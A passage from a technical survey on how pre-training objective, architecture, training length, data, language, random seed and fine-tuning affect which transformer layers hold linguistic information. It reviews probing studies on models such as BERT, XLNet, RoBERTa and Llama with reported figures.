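Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared masked and left-to-right training in models of 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters, using the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Masked training had its biggest advantage in question answering. Left-to-right training did equally well at labelling individual tokens, mainly names, and was clearly ahead at 610 million parameters. The researchers suggest that recognising a name depends less on context from both sides. Left-to-right training was also ahead on every type of task early in training, and models that spent the first quarter of their training on it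 and the rest on masked prediction beat models trained only on masked prediction.

These scores measure whole models after fine-tuning, during which even the left-to-right models could attend in both directions. If a model labels names better, its frozen vectors might already have made names easy to identify, at whatever layer, or its weights might have been a good starting point for learning to find them. The scores can't show which explanation is right.

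*Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced Ettin, a set of paired encoders and GPT-style models with up to 1 billion parameters, and tested the effect of switching a model to the other objective. At 400 million parameters, the encoder scored 91.3 on one language-understanding benchmark and the GPT-style model scored 88.2. Further training on masked prediction lowered the GPT-style model's score to 87.6. On a second benchmark, the same switch raised its score from 39.93 to 41.44, closing most of the gap with the encoder, which scored 42.24.

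Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had more success with switching objectives. In their experiments, giving masked training to a left-to-right model worked better than giving the same amount of extra masked training to a model trained that way from the start. The first objective seems to have a lasting effect, but whether that effect is good or bad varies between the two studies.

Both groups have released their models, so researchers could probe matched pairs layer by layer, but they would have to choose carefully which token's vectors to probe. In "The boy that holds the keys", a GPT-style model's vector at "boy" cannot reflect the words that follow, while an encoder's can. A probe for the grammatical role of "boy" would therefore do better on the encoder at every layer above the embeddings, however the objective had changed the order of processing. A fairer test would use a position where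 both models' vectors can reflect all the relevant words, such as the end of the sentence. But the GPT-style vector there is also used to predict the next token, which might make information about earlier words harder to extract from the top layers.

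## Effects of data, training length, architecture and random seed

BERT-large and ModernBERT both learn by filling in masked tokens, but BERT-large's last layer can be far more useful than ModernBERT's, so the pre-training objective can't be the only thing that determines where information sits. Released models also differ in architecture, training text, training length and random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training text). Separating these effects takes experiments that change one factor at a time. A few groups have run such experiments, but most measured the model's overall performance rather than which layers hold the information.

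### Architecture

*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* compares the released BERT-large and ModernBERT models. On MTOP, a collection of requests to digital assistants, the last layer was a much better source of task-relevant information in BERT-large than in ModernBERT, and selecting four layers helped ModernBERT far more. If the embeddings are layer 0, the selected layers are 2, 4, 5 and 16 in ModernBERT and 10, 20, 21 and 22 out of 24 in BERT-large. The paper gives the first layer after the embeddings the number 0, so it lists the ModernBERT layers as 1, 3, 4 and 15.

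The method fits a linear regression from each layer's vectors to the labels and picks one layer to start with. It then removes from the other layers whatever the chosen one can already predict of them, and looks for the layer that best accounts for the remaining errors. At each step it picks the layer with the lowest value of

error + α(1 − isotropy) + γ(redundancy) − η(class separation)

where isotropy is high if the vectors spread evenly over many directions, redundancy is similarity to the layers already chosen, and α, γ and η are fixed weights. A layer can therefore win because of its geometry, or lose because it resembles a layer already on the list. In one test on ModernBERT, choosing by error alone gave 90.93% on MTOP, while the full formula gave 95.96%.

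Simpler choices of layers do almost as well:

| Layers of ModernBERT given to the classifier | Accuracy on MTOP |
|---|---|
| The last one | 78.07 |
| The last four | 79.23 |
| Two at random | 89.07 |
| Three at random | 88.57 |
| Four at random | 93.88 |
| The four with the most accurate probes | 94.55 |
| Four chosen by the formula | 94.48 |

Four random layers come within 0.6 points of the selected layers 2, 4, 5 and 16, so the selection is weak evidence of where ModernBERT holds the information. The poor results from its top layers are more informative. In a separate set of runs, layer 4 alone reached 92.50%, against 81.37% for the last layer. The top layers may still hold the information, because every classifier trained for only 15 passes over the data with the same small learning rate, and classifiers can take longer to learn from vectors that vary mostly along a few directions.

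The late layers selected for BERT may also be a poor guide to where task-relevant information is. For BERT-base, the study trained a classifier on each of the 220 possible sets of three layers. The best set on MTOP was layers 4, 7 and 12, which scored 97.83%. The formula picked layers 7, 11 and 12, which scored 96.67%.

MTOP also exaggerates the contrast between the two models, because BERT-large already scores close to 100% without layer selection. On Banking77, a set of questions from bank customers, selecting four layers adds 20.0 points for BERT-large and 23.0 for ModernBERT. BERT-large has two more layers than ModernBERT but gains less on average over seven tasks (5.8 points against 10.6), which doesn't fit the study's suggestion that deeper models benefit more from layer selection. ModernBERT also restricts attention in most layers, does not rescale its running vector, and was trained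 with more masked tokens and on far more text. Any of these differences could weaken its last layer for such tasks, and a comparison of released models can't show which.

Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, changed the architecture under controlled conditions. Residual connections normally give every earlier layer's output equal weight. Their model, Every Layer Counts BERT, learns the weights during pre-training:

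input to layer n = Σ α(i, n) × output of layer i, summed over i = 0, …, n−1

For each layer n, the weights α are positive and sum to one. Charpentier and Samuel compared this model with LTG-BERT, which they had modified to build it, training both with the same masked objective on the same small text collections (10 million and 100 million words).

The learned weights are far from equal. Layers 1 to 5 give heavy weight to the embeddings. Layers 6 to 10 give almost no weight to layers 0 to 3 and rely on the three layers just below them, along with layers 4 and 5. At layer 12 the embeddings have the third-largest weight, which Charpentier and Samuel think restores surface information needed to predict the masked token. This would fit Voita and colleagues' evidence that token identity becomes prominent again near the top of a masked model. At a masked position, though, the embedding is only the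 mask token's, so the useful surface information would have to come from the surrounding words through attention.

These weights come from a version of the model that gives every layer's output the same length, which makes the weights comparable. After training on 100 million words, that version preferred the grammatical sentence in 85.1% of the pairs in BLiMP, a grammar test, compared with 85.8% for LTG-BERT. Two models can therefore do about equally well on grammar while routing information between layers quite differently. Charpentier and Samuel did not probe the layers, so it is unknown how this routing affects what information can be read from each layer. In such a model, a word's identity could be hard to read from layer 10 and easy to read from layer 12 just because layer 12 has direct access to the embeddings.

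### Training length

Researchers study the effect of training length by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Checkpoints from one run share their architecture, training text and initial weights, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. However, the learning rate changes during a run, so a checkpoint saved halfway is not quite the same as a model whose training was planned to end there.

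The most detailed evidence on location comes from Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*. They used five runs of BERT-base from a set of models that Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) had released as the MultiBERTs. The earliest saved checkpoint, at 20,000 training steps, already did nearly as well as the final model on many tasks, so they retrained the first stretch themselves and saved 29 more checkpoints per run. In all, they probed 290 models on nine tasks, using a linear probe with mixing weights over all the layers. The centre of gravity moved in stages:

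- Between 100 and 1,000 steps, it dropped into the lower half of the model for every task.
- Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, it climbed while the probes' scores rose steeply.
- Up to about 500,000 steps, the tasks separated. Grammatical tasks settled near the middle, the topic of a text moved lower, and sentiment and inference between sentences moved higher.

Scores and locations therefore settle at different times. Part-of-speech labelling reached more than 90% of its final score within 10,000 steps, 0.5% of the full 2 million. The ordering of tasks that Tenney and colleagues compared to a pipeline appeared much later. A probing study of a briefly trained model could find good scores for several tasks in the same layers, even though more training would have separated them. The original BERT trained for about half as long as the MultiBERTs, but still well past the point where the centres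 settled.

Some of this movement may come from other changes during training rather than from information moving between layers. The probe mixes the layers' vectors without first scaling them to the same length, and the lengths probably change during training, which would change the mixing weights too. The kinds of example a probe gets right also change. Scores for pronouns and determiners level off early, while those for nouns and for the names of people and organisations keep improving. If names need more layers than pronouns do, a task's centre could rise as the probes begin to get the names right.

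*Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found movement in the opposite direction. It probed checkpoints from a retraining of XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. Linguistic information shifted to lower layers as training went on, and some lower layers ended up better than the last one. On many languages and tasks, the finished model did worse than earlier checkpoints. Both results can be right if centres of gravity climb early in training, as layers above the embeddings become useful, and linguistic information later becomes harder to read near the top, as the top layers specialise in predicting masked tokens. Neither study tested this explanation.

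In GPT-style models, the effect of further training depends on which property is probed. Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B for inflections and lexemes (dictionary entries). Inflection accuracy was high at the earliest checkpoints and rose only slightly afterwards. Lexeme accuracy was highest early in training and then tended to fall, especially in the later layers. An early checkpoint would therefore show nearly the same pattern across layers as the fully trained model for inflection, but would understate how much lexeme accuracy drops from earlier to later layers.

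Many checkpoint studies show when a model acquires information but not in which layers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, retrained RoBERTa-base for a million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints. On average, their linguistic probes made 97% of their improvement in the first 20% of training, while tests of facts and common sense mostly needed more than half of training. The linguistic probes used a learned mixture of all the layers, and the published scores don't show how that mixture changed.

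### Data and language

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of the training text by training RoBERTa separately on about 12 GB each of Wikipedia, news and stories. All three models learned linguistic knowledge before factual knowledge. The source of the text affected scores on the linguistic probes less than scores on the factual tests, and the model trained on stories learned facts very slowly. Cutting Wikipedia from 12 GB to 4 GB made little difference to the final scores. A 36 GB mixture of all three sources gave the best results, which the researchers attribute more to variety than to quantity, though the mixture had more of both. Because the linguistic probes again mixed all the layers, the experiment can't show whether training on news rather than Wikipedia changes the depth at which a model holds grammatical information.

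The retraining in *Subspace Chronicles* is a smaller test of the effect of data. The exact text used to train the MultiBERTs isn't public, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues assembled a similar collection. They trained on it from the same initial weights. Between steps 20,000 and 40,000, where the two sets of checkpoints overlap, their results closely matched. This suggests small differences in the text matter little, but both collections consisted of Wikipedia and books.

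*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* makes the broader claim that models trained on large and varied collections spread useful information over more of their layers. Most of the evidence comes from image models, which differ in pre-training objective as well as data. The pattern also has exceptions. For recognising car models, the paper's method selected the last three layers of both DINOv3, which was trained on a large and varied collection, and MAE, which was trained on the much narrower ImageNet.

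The effect of language is harder to isolate than that of the text's source, because the vocabulary, the amount of text and the probing data usually change with the language. In *'Layer su Layer'*, Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026) compared four released models on Italian: an Italian BERT, multilingual BERT, UmBERTo (an Italian model based on RoBERTa) and XLM-R. They studied phrases that repeat a noun around a preposition, such as "porta a porta" (door to door). For each layer, they trained one probe to distinguish these phrases from lookalikes and another to classify whether a phrase expressed succession, contact or accumulation. Both probes used the layer's vector at the preposition.

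All four models distinguished the phrases from lookalikes better than fastText's context-free vectors did, but only from the middle layers upwards. The baseline for meaning was stronger. It used a fastText vector for the noun in its singular or plural form, and the noun's number is a strong clue because the accumulation phrases use plurals. The models beat this baseline only in their highest layers.

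Gorzoni and colleagues also tested the probes on two prepositions absent from the training data, "per" (by) and "dopo" (after). In the lowest layers, probes on the preposition's vector did little better than the baseline. Accuracy then rose sharply between layers 4 and 8. When they replaced the preposition with a token for unknown words, accuracy started higher and rose steadily to nearly 90%. The late rise for real prepositions therefore seems to occur partly because the word's identity dominates its vector in the lower layers, and not only because the model needs several layers to collect context.

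The multilingual models were noticeably worse than the Italian models at identifying the meaning of Italian phrases, but almost as good as the English models on English phrases. Performance improved with depth in a broadly similar way in all four models. Training on many languages may therefore have reduced how much information a probe can extract without greatly changing which layers hold it. However, the models also differ in vocabulary and in how much Italian text they were trained on, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

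Comparing languages within a single model avoids differences between models. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* applied its selection method to a 22-layer multilingual model in ten languages. The method chose layer 7 for all ten, and the last layer for every language except Urdu, where it chose the one below. Using four selected layers instead of the last one raised accuracy from 71.7% to 79.6% in Urdu but only from 85.2% to 86.6% in English. The selected layers were much the same across languages even where the benefit was very different. However, the method penalises similar layers, so this result can't rule out smaller shifts in where the useful information is located.

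Some properties have different profiles in different languages. Li and Subramani tested the same range of models on Turkish, Russian, Chinese, German and French. Averaged over those models, a linear probe's accuracy on Turkish lexemes fell from about 95% in the early layers to 25% in the late ones, while for Russian and Chinese it stayed between 60% and 80%. Accuracy on inflection was above 90% at most depths in every language but Turkish, where it was slightly lower. The steep Turkish profile may partly reflect a harder task, because Turkish builds many forms from one root. Its test data therefore contain many rare forms, and the probes made most of their mistakes on rare forms.

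An effect of the training objective can also be mistaken for an effect of language. *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?* (2020) probed multilingual models for typological properties, the grammatical features by which languages differ, such as word order. In LASER and XLM, these were easiest to read from the first two layers and became harder to read in later ones. In multilingual BERT and XLM-R, they were about equally easy to read throughout. The study attributes the difference to an objective in LASER and XLM that trains the model to treat different languages alike, which favors discarding language-specific information in the upper layers. LASER is also a recurrent network rather than a Transformer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

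### Random seed

Two models with the same architecture, training text and objective can still differ because of their random seeds. To measure this, Sellam and colleagues trained the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT-base models that differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training examples. On most language-understanding tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25. It scored above all of them at recognising duplicate questions and below all of them at answering questions about a passage. The MultiBERTs were trained for longer and on longer sequences than the original, which may explain these two gaps.

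The evidence on how the pre-training seed affects layer profiles comes from five BERT runs that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed. Each task's centre of gravity and the probes' scores varied little between seeds. The depth at which a task's information is easiest to read therefore seems fairly stable across runs of BERT's training procedure. Results can also vary with the probe's own seed, and this variation was considerable for GridLoc.

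The directions in which the models store the information were quite different. A linear probe for a task with several labels picks out a set of directions in the 768-dimensional space of hidden vectors. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that two probes use, the angles between the two sets are

angles = arccos(singular values of Q_Aᵀ Q_B)

An angle of 0° means a shared direction and 90° means no overlap. The angles were consistently above 80° between models with different seeds, and around 60° between models with the same initial weights but slightly different training text. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that initial conditions affect the representations more than small changes in the data do.

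The large angles could arise even if the models worked in the same way. Suppose one model stores grammatical number in the fifth entry of its vectors, and a second model is identical except that its entries are reordered, which puts number in the six-hundredth. The angle between their probes is 90°, but the models make the same predictions. Nothing makes models with different initial weights use the entries in the same order, so a probe trained on one seed would be useless on another even if their layer profiles matched.

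van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the question to GPT-style models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Linguistic probes over a mixture of all the layers gave similar results across seeds, as did the models' accuracy on most tests. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and both had suffered sudden jumps in training error. Similar accuracy also concealed many different answers. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van der Wal and colleagues did not publish layer profiles, but the outliers are a warning for any study that relies on a single released model.

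Some published gaps between models may be small enough to come from variation between random seeds. Fayyaz and colleagues found centres of gravity for dependency labels of 6.52 in BERT and 6.11 in XLNet, but they tested only one model of each kind. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues computed their centres from mixing weights rather than compression, so their results can't supply the missing margin of error. If, in an invented example, five BERT seeds had centres of 6.3, 6.5, 6.5, 6.6 and 6.7, their standard deviation would be 0.15. If XLNet varied as much, the difference between one BERT and one XLNet would have a standard deviation of about 0.21. The gap of 0.41 would be about twice that, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap between BERT and ELECTRA for entities, 6.55 against 6.36, would be well within the range of chance. XLNet's centre is earlier than BERT's on all five tasks,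 but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, since one unusual seed could shift all five.

Sellam and colleagues provide a method for settling such questions, the Multi-Bootstrap. It draws a new set of seeds at random from the available ones, with repeats allowed, does the same with the test examples, and recomputes the average score:

θ* = (1/n) Σ L*(Sⱼ), summed over the n redrawn seeds Sⱼ

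where L* is a model's score on the redrawn examples. The spread of θ* over many repetitions gives the margin of error. Their proof covers scores that are averages over examples, such as a probe's accuracy at one layer, and they expect the method to work for many others. With 25 BERTs and a single XLNet, it could establish that this particular XLNet differs from a typical BERT. To show that XLNet's training procedure moves information to earlier layers, someone would have to pre-train XLNet several times.

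## How fine-tuning on a task moves information between layers

A company that sorts film reviews with BERT normally runs a copy of Google's released model that has been fine-tuned on labelled reviews. Fine-tuning can change every weight. The last layer now has to supply one vector, usually the classification token's, that an output step can use to classify a review as positive or not, instead of identifying masked tokens. A layer profile of the frozen model therefore describes hidden vectors that the fine-tuned copy may never produce.

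### Losses in the upper layers

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks from the GLUE collection. They then froze the models and trained linear probes on every layer to predict parts of speech, phrases and semantic tags (categories of word meaning).

In fine-tuned BERT, the probes generally did as well as in the pre-trained model up to layer 9, after which their scores fell. The main exception was the model fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its scores began to fall between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the decline began at about layer 5 and was much larger, with accuracy dropping by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet.

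The loss also depended on the task. Linguistic information stayed readable in the higher layers after fine-tuning on MRPC (spotting paraphrases), STS (rating how similar two sentences are) and RTE (a smaller dataset much like MNLI). It became harder to read there after fine-tuning on SST (film reviews), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and MNLI. Durrani and colleagues concluded that the first three tasks rely more on linguistic knowledge.

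They also ranked the individual entries of the hidden vectors by how much each helps a probe. A word has 9,984 entries across the 13 layers. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy from the most and least useful 5% of these entries, before and after fine-tuning on QNLI.

| Model | Most useful, before | Most useful, after | Least useful, before | Least useful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 94.6 |
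| RoBERTa | 96.7 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 84.3 |
| XLNet | 96.5 | 94.7 | 91.2 | 10.3 |

Before fine-tuning, even the least useful entries were enough to identify most parts of speech. Afterwards, XLNet still had this information, but in fewer places. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the most useful entries also shifted towards the lower layers, because the upper layers lost so much information that the lower ones held a larger share of what was left. The shift isn't evidence that fine-tuning moved information downwards, since neither model matched its pre-trained scores at any layer, although the shortfall in the best layers was under 2%.

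Durrani and colleagues connect this to the effect of removing layers. Without its bottom six layers, RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.4% to 61.6%, but without its top six it was still 84.4%. BERT's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 78.4% without its bottom six layers and to 81.2% without its top six. They suggest that BERT loses less accuracy without its lower layers because its upper layers still hold linguistic information. But removing the bottom six layers also feeds word embeddings straight into layer 7, which never received them in pre-training, and RoBERTa may adapt less well to this change.

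### Shifts in the centre of gravity

Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA on MNLI and repeated their compression measurements. Their scores give these centres of gravity before and after:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 6.52 → 6.40 | 6.11 → 5.77 | 6.70 → 6.55 |
| Entities | 6.55 → 6.43 | 6.02 → 5.78 | 6.36 → 6.18 |
| Semantic roles | 6.32 → 6.24 | 5.98 → 5.72 | 6.36 → 6.25 |
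| Coreference | 6.53 → 6.38 | 6.14 → 6.00 | 6.82 → 6.64 |
| Relations | 6.62 → 6.69 | 6.42 → 6.26 | 6.65 → 6.57 |

The centre moves to an earlier layer in 14 of the 15 cases, and XLNet's moves furthest on every task except coreference. These shifts look small because they average over 13 layers. At layer 12, XLNet's compression for dependency labels falls from 7.26 to 3.08, while BERT's falls from 11.06 to 9.76 and ELECTRA's from 13.62 to 11.98. Nearly all of XLNet's shift for dependency labels comes from layers 10 to 12; without them, its centre would move by only 0.03 instead of 0.34.

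Entities are a partial exception. In XLNet, fine-tuning made them easier to extract at layers 4 to 9, with the largest gain at layer 7 (from 14.29 to 15.61), and harder to extract at layers 10 to 12.

The upper layers also gained information about the new task. When Fayyaz and colleagues repeated their layer-by-layer classifier test on the fine-tuned models, XLNet's last layers did better than BERT's, though they had done no better before fine-tuning. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that XLNet's upper layers change more easily because they start with less linguistic information. Another possible reason is that fine-tuning is the first training to shape XLNet's top content vectors directly, but that wouldn't explain the large losses in RoBERTa, whose pre-training is much closer to BERT's.

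### Representational similarity analysis

A probe detects changes only in the property it predicts. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a technique from neuroscience, compares two sets of vectors without any labels:

1. Run the same n inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning, and take the vectors from one layer of each.
2. Within each model, compute the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors.
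3. Compute the correlation between the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 similarities.

Suppose three words have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the RSA score is above 0.99, because the pattern is almost the same. If it changes them to 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is about −0.3. Unlike a trained probe, RSA is unaffected by reordering the entries of every vector in the same way.

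Using 5,000 sentences, Fayyaz and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MNLI changed XLNet drastically but mainly affected the top layers of BERT and ELECTRA. An earlier paper, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020), also found that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI changed mostly the top layers, as did fine-tuning on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. In the same study, fine-tuning on dependency parsing, which requires the grammatical structure of the whole sentence, changed the vectors from about layer 5 upwards.

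Each layer works on the output of the one below, so small changes can accumulate into large ones near the top even if fine-tuning did not alter the upper layers' weights most. To address this, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, took a fine-tuned BERT-large and reset one layer at a time to its pre-trained weights. Resetting any one of the lowest eleven layers had little effect on the final vectors, while resetting a middle or upper layer had more. This supports the usual view that fine-tuning mainly changes the upper layers, though several small changes in the lower layers could still matter together.

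Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning greatly changed the vectors for sentences like those used in fine-tuning, but vectors for other kinds of text stayed close to the pre-trained ones. Researchers often run RSA and probes on general text, so they may underestimate how much the model has changed on the inputs it was fine-tuned for.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) examined the geometry of several BERT variants and concluded that fine-tuning changes the vectors in the higher layers, but not arbitrarily.

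### Question-answering models

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, looked at which information survives when the task is to answer questions. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD and on bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles with a vocabulary of about 230 words. They fine-tuned BERT-large on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several parts of a text.

In BERT-base, fine-tuning barely affected how well probes could identify entities, coreference and relations. Its effect on how well they could identify question type, such as whether a question asks for a person or a number, depended on the dataset. Fine-tuning on SQuAD made question type easier to identify from layer 5 upwards, while fine-tuning on bAbI made it harder, probably because the fixed sentence patterns in bAbI's puzzles reveal the kind of answer. Probe results for BERT-large fine-tuned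 on HotpotQA mostly matched those for the pre-trained model until the last layers, where information about entities and coreference declined.

Van Aken and colleagues also plotted the token vectors for individual questions in two dimensions and described four phases. One SQuAD question was "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" and its answer was "detention".

- In the early layers, words cluster by topic, with school words in one group and countries in another.
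- In the middle layers, "detention" lies close to the countries whose schools use it.
- In higher layers, the words of the question lie close to the sentence that contains the answer.
- In the last layers, "detention" stands apart from the other words.

Their probe results are consistent with the third phase, since the relevant sentences were easiest to identify in the higher layers. The plots are weaker evidence, because they show selected examples and reduce hundreds of dimensions to two. *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020) reached a different result using Integrated Gradients, which divides the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. It found that the initial layers focus on the interaction between question and passage, and later layers on context and refining the answer. The layers that contribute most to matching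 a question with a passage need not be those where a plot shows the two close together.

### The amount of fine-tuning

The tasks that Durrani and colleagues compared also differ greatly in size. RTE, MRPC and STS, which left linguistic information readable in the higher layers, have only a few thousand training examples each, while SST has 67,000, QNLI over 100,000 and MNLI 393,000. RTE and MNLI are almost the same task but fall into different groups, and the linguistic knowledge they require does not easily explain this.

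In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) tested the effect of data size by fine-tuning BERT-base on full datasets and on smaller samples, for five passes each. They used linear probes to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had swapped places. On pre-trained BERT, the probe's accuracy at layer 12 was 83.2%. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added or removed.

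| Fine-tuning task (full size) | All examples | 7,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (8,500) | +6.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +4.9 |
| Paraphrases, MRPC (3,600) | −3.9 | | −3.5 | −2.3 |
| Film reviews, SST (67,000) | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| Duplicate questions (364,000) | −29.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| Inference, MNLI (393,000) | −19.5 | −8.8 | −6.4 | −3.1 |

Accuracy fell to 54.1%, barely better than guessing, with all the duplicate questions, but was 77.5% with 7,000 of them. At layer 2, by contrast, no dataset changed the score by much more than two points.

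A larger dataset offers more variety but also leads to more weight updates. To separate these effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues gave every model the same number of updates, equal to one pass over the full dataset. A model that saw all 364,000 duplicate questions once and a model that saw 7,000 of them about 52 times differed by only 0.1 points at layer 12. The number of updates therefore seems to cause most of the loss.

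Mehrafarin and colleagues also argue that models fine-tuned on equal amounts of data hold similar linguistic information whatever the task, but their own figures don't fully support this. With 1,000 examples, training on grammaticality raised the score by 4.9 points, while training on film reviews lowered it by 3.2. Judging grammaticality involves noticing words in the wrong order, so the task at least influences the direction of the change. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the results of Durrani and colleagues either. In RoBERTa, the least useful entries gave a part-of-speech accuracy of 84.8% after fine-tuning on MNLI but only 60.4% after SST, which has about a sixth as many examples.

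### Movement between tokens

An apparent gain or loss can also come from pooling, the way a researcher merges the token vectors into a single sentence vector. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, compared two common choices, taking the classification token's vector and averaging the vectors of all the tokens. They used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a similar model that reuses the same weights in every layer. For the task about swapped words, fine-tuning changed accuracy by these amounts on average over layers 7 to 12:

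| Model | Fine-tuning task | Classification token | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Grammaticality | +4.73 | +1.45 |
| RoBERTa | Grammaticality | +5.35 | +1.74 |
| ALBERT | Grammaticality | +3.39 | +0.66 |
| BERT | Film reviews | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | Film reviews | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Fine-tuning on grammaticality improves the word-order score from the classification token, but most of this gain disappears when the token vectors are averaged instead. Averaging the pre-trained model's token vectors already gives about as good a score, because the information about word order is spread over the other tokens before fine-tuning. A researcher who used only the classification token might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model about word order.

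Attention patterns suggest how task information reaches the classification token after fine-tuning. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge grammaticality from the classification token, as is usual, that token spread its attention over more of the sentence in the last three layers. Its attention changed much less when they fine-tuned the model using the average of all the tokens instead.

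Using only the classification token can also understate the loss from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on film reviews lowered its score for detecting swapped clauses by only 0.63 points with the classification token, but by 3.83 points with the average of the token representations. The pre-trained model's classification token already scored poorly on this task, so its score had less room to fall.

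### Lost information and hidden information

A falling probe score could mean that fine-tuning has destroyed the information or only that it has made the information harder to extract. If the fine-tuned model still gives every text a different set of vectors, fine-tuning has destroyed no information in the strict sense of mutual information. Mosbach and colleagues, who used linear probes, say they cannot tell whether fine-tuning removed linguistic knowledge or only made it no longer linearly separable.

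Scale alone could produce a loss. Suppose that a layer marks singular nouns with +1 and plural nouns with −1 along some direction, and fine-tuning shrinks these values to +0.01 and −0.01. To make equally confident predictions, a linear probe now needs a weight 100 times as large. The probes that Durrani and colleagues used minimise

−Σ log p(label | h) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

where θ stands for the probe's weights. With a weight 100 times as large, the last term is 10,000 times as large. The probe might therefore ignore a distinction that is still perfectly clear in the vectors. Rescaling the vectors before probing would test whether this accounts for part of the collapse in XLNet.

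A layer can still hold a lot of information after a large drop in compression. Fine-tuning XLNet cuts compression for entities at layer 12 by about half, from 10.84 to 5.38, but sending the labels with the probe still takes less than a fifth of the bits needed without it.

Mosbach and colleagues also reattached the original masked-prediction heads of BERT and RoBERTa to the fine-tuned models. The models had become worse at predicting masked tokens, especially after fine-tuning on film reviews. The researchers then replaced fine-tuned layers with the pre-trained ones, starting from the top, and found that changes in the last layers caused most of the decline. The lower layers must therefore still produce vectors that the original upper layers can use.

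Further fine-tuning can reverse a drop in probe scores. Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and then on grammaticality, and its probe scores became similar to those of a model trained only on grammaticality. But when they trained on the 364,000 duplicate questions and then on the 3,600 paraphrase pairs, the scores stayed close to where the duplicate questions had left them. A recovery doesn't prove that the information had survived in the upper layers, because the model could have brought it up again from lower layers or relearned it from the second task.

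### Which layers to adapt

The studies of BERT trained every layer and measured where the changes occurred. Recent work examines which layers to train. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a GPT-style model with 32 layers, they added these matrices to eight early layers, eight middle layers, eight late layers, or all 32.

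The best layers to train depended on what the model had to learn. For new words with familiar meanings, training the early layers gave 97.2% accuracy on direct and reworded questions, compared with 76.3% for the late layers and 99.7% for all the layers. For new facts, training the late layers worked better than training the early ones (52.1% against 32.4%), but training all the layers reached 89.6%. For invented causal rules and multi-step procedures, training the middle layers generalized to new cases better than training the early or late layers.

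When only the early layers were trained, the model applied its new words correctly in 40.6% of new cases, compared with 84.9% when all layers were trained. But it was better at not applying them where they didn't belong (68.0% against 39.7%). A single accuracy score would not show both effects.

This agrees with the finding of Merchant and colleagues that the depth of the change depends on the task. It doesn't support a general rule that the top layers are the ones to train. The pattern across layers also varies between models. Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiment on four other models, and the late layers did better than the early ones at applying new facts in all five. But the choice of model explained more of the variation in the results (34.2%) than the kind of learning did (25.0%).

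In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend training the lower half of a model and freezing the upper half. They continued the pre-training of Qwen3-0.6B, a small GPT-style model, on Chinese text and tested it on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The model scored 29.4% with the lower half trained, 26.6% with all layers trained and 25.4% with the upper half trained. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The last two scores are close to that, which makes the comparison weak evidence. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings on BERT. Continued pre-training keeps the same prediction task, so the upper layers already produce the kind of output it requires, whereas fine-tuning BERT to classify reviews requires a new kind of output from them.

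## Whether the model uses the information found in a layer

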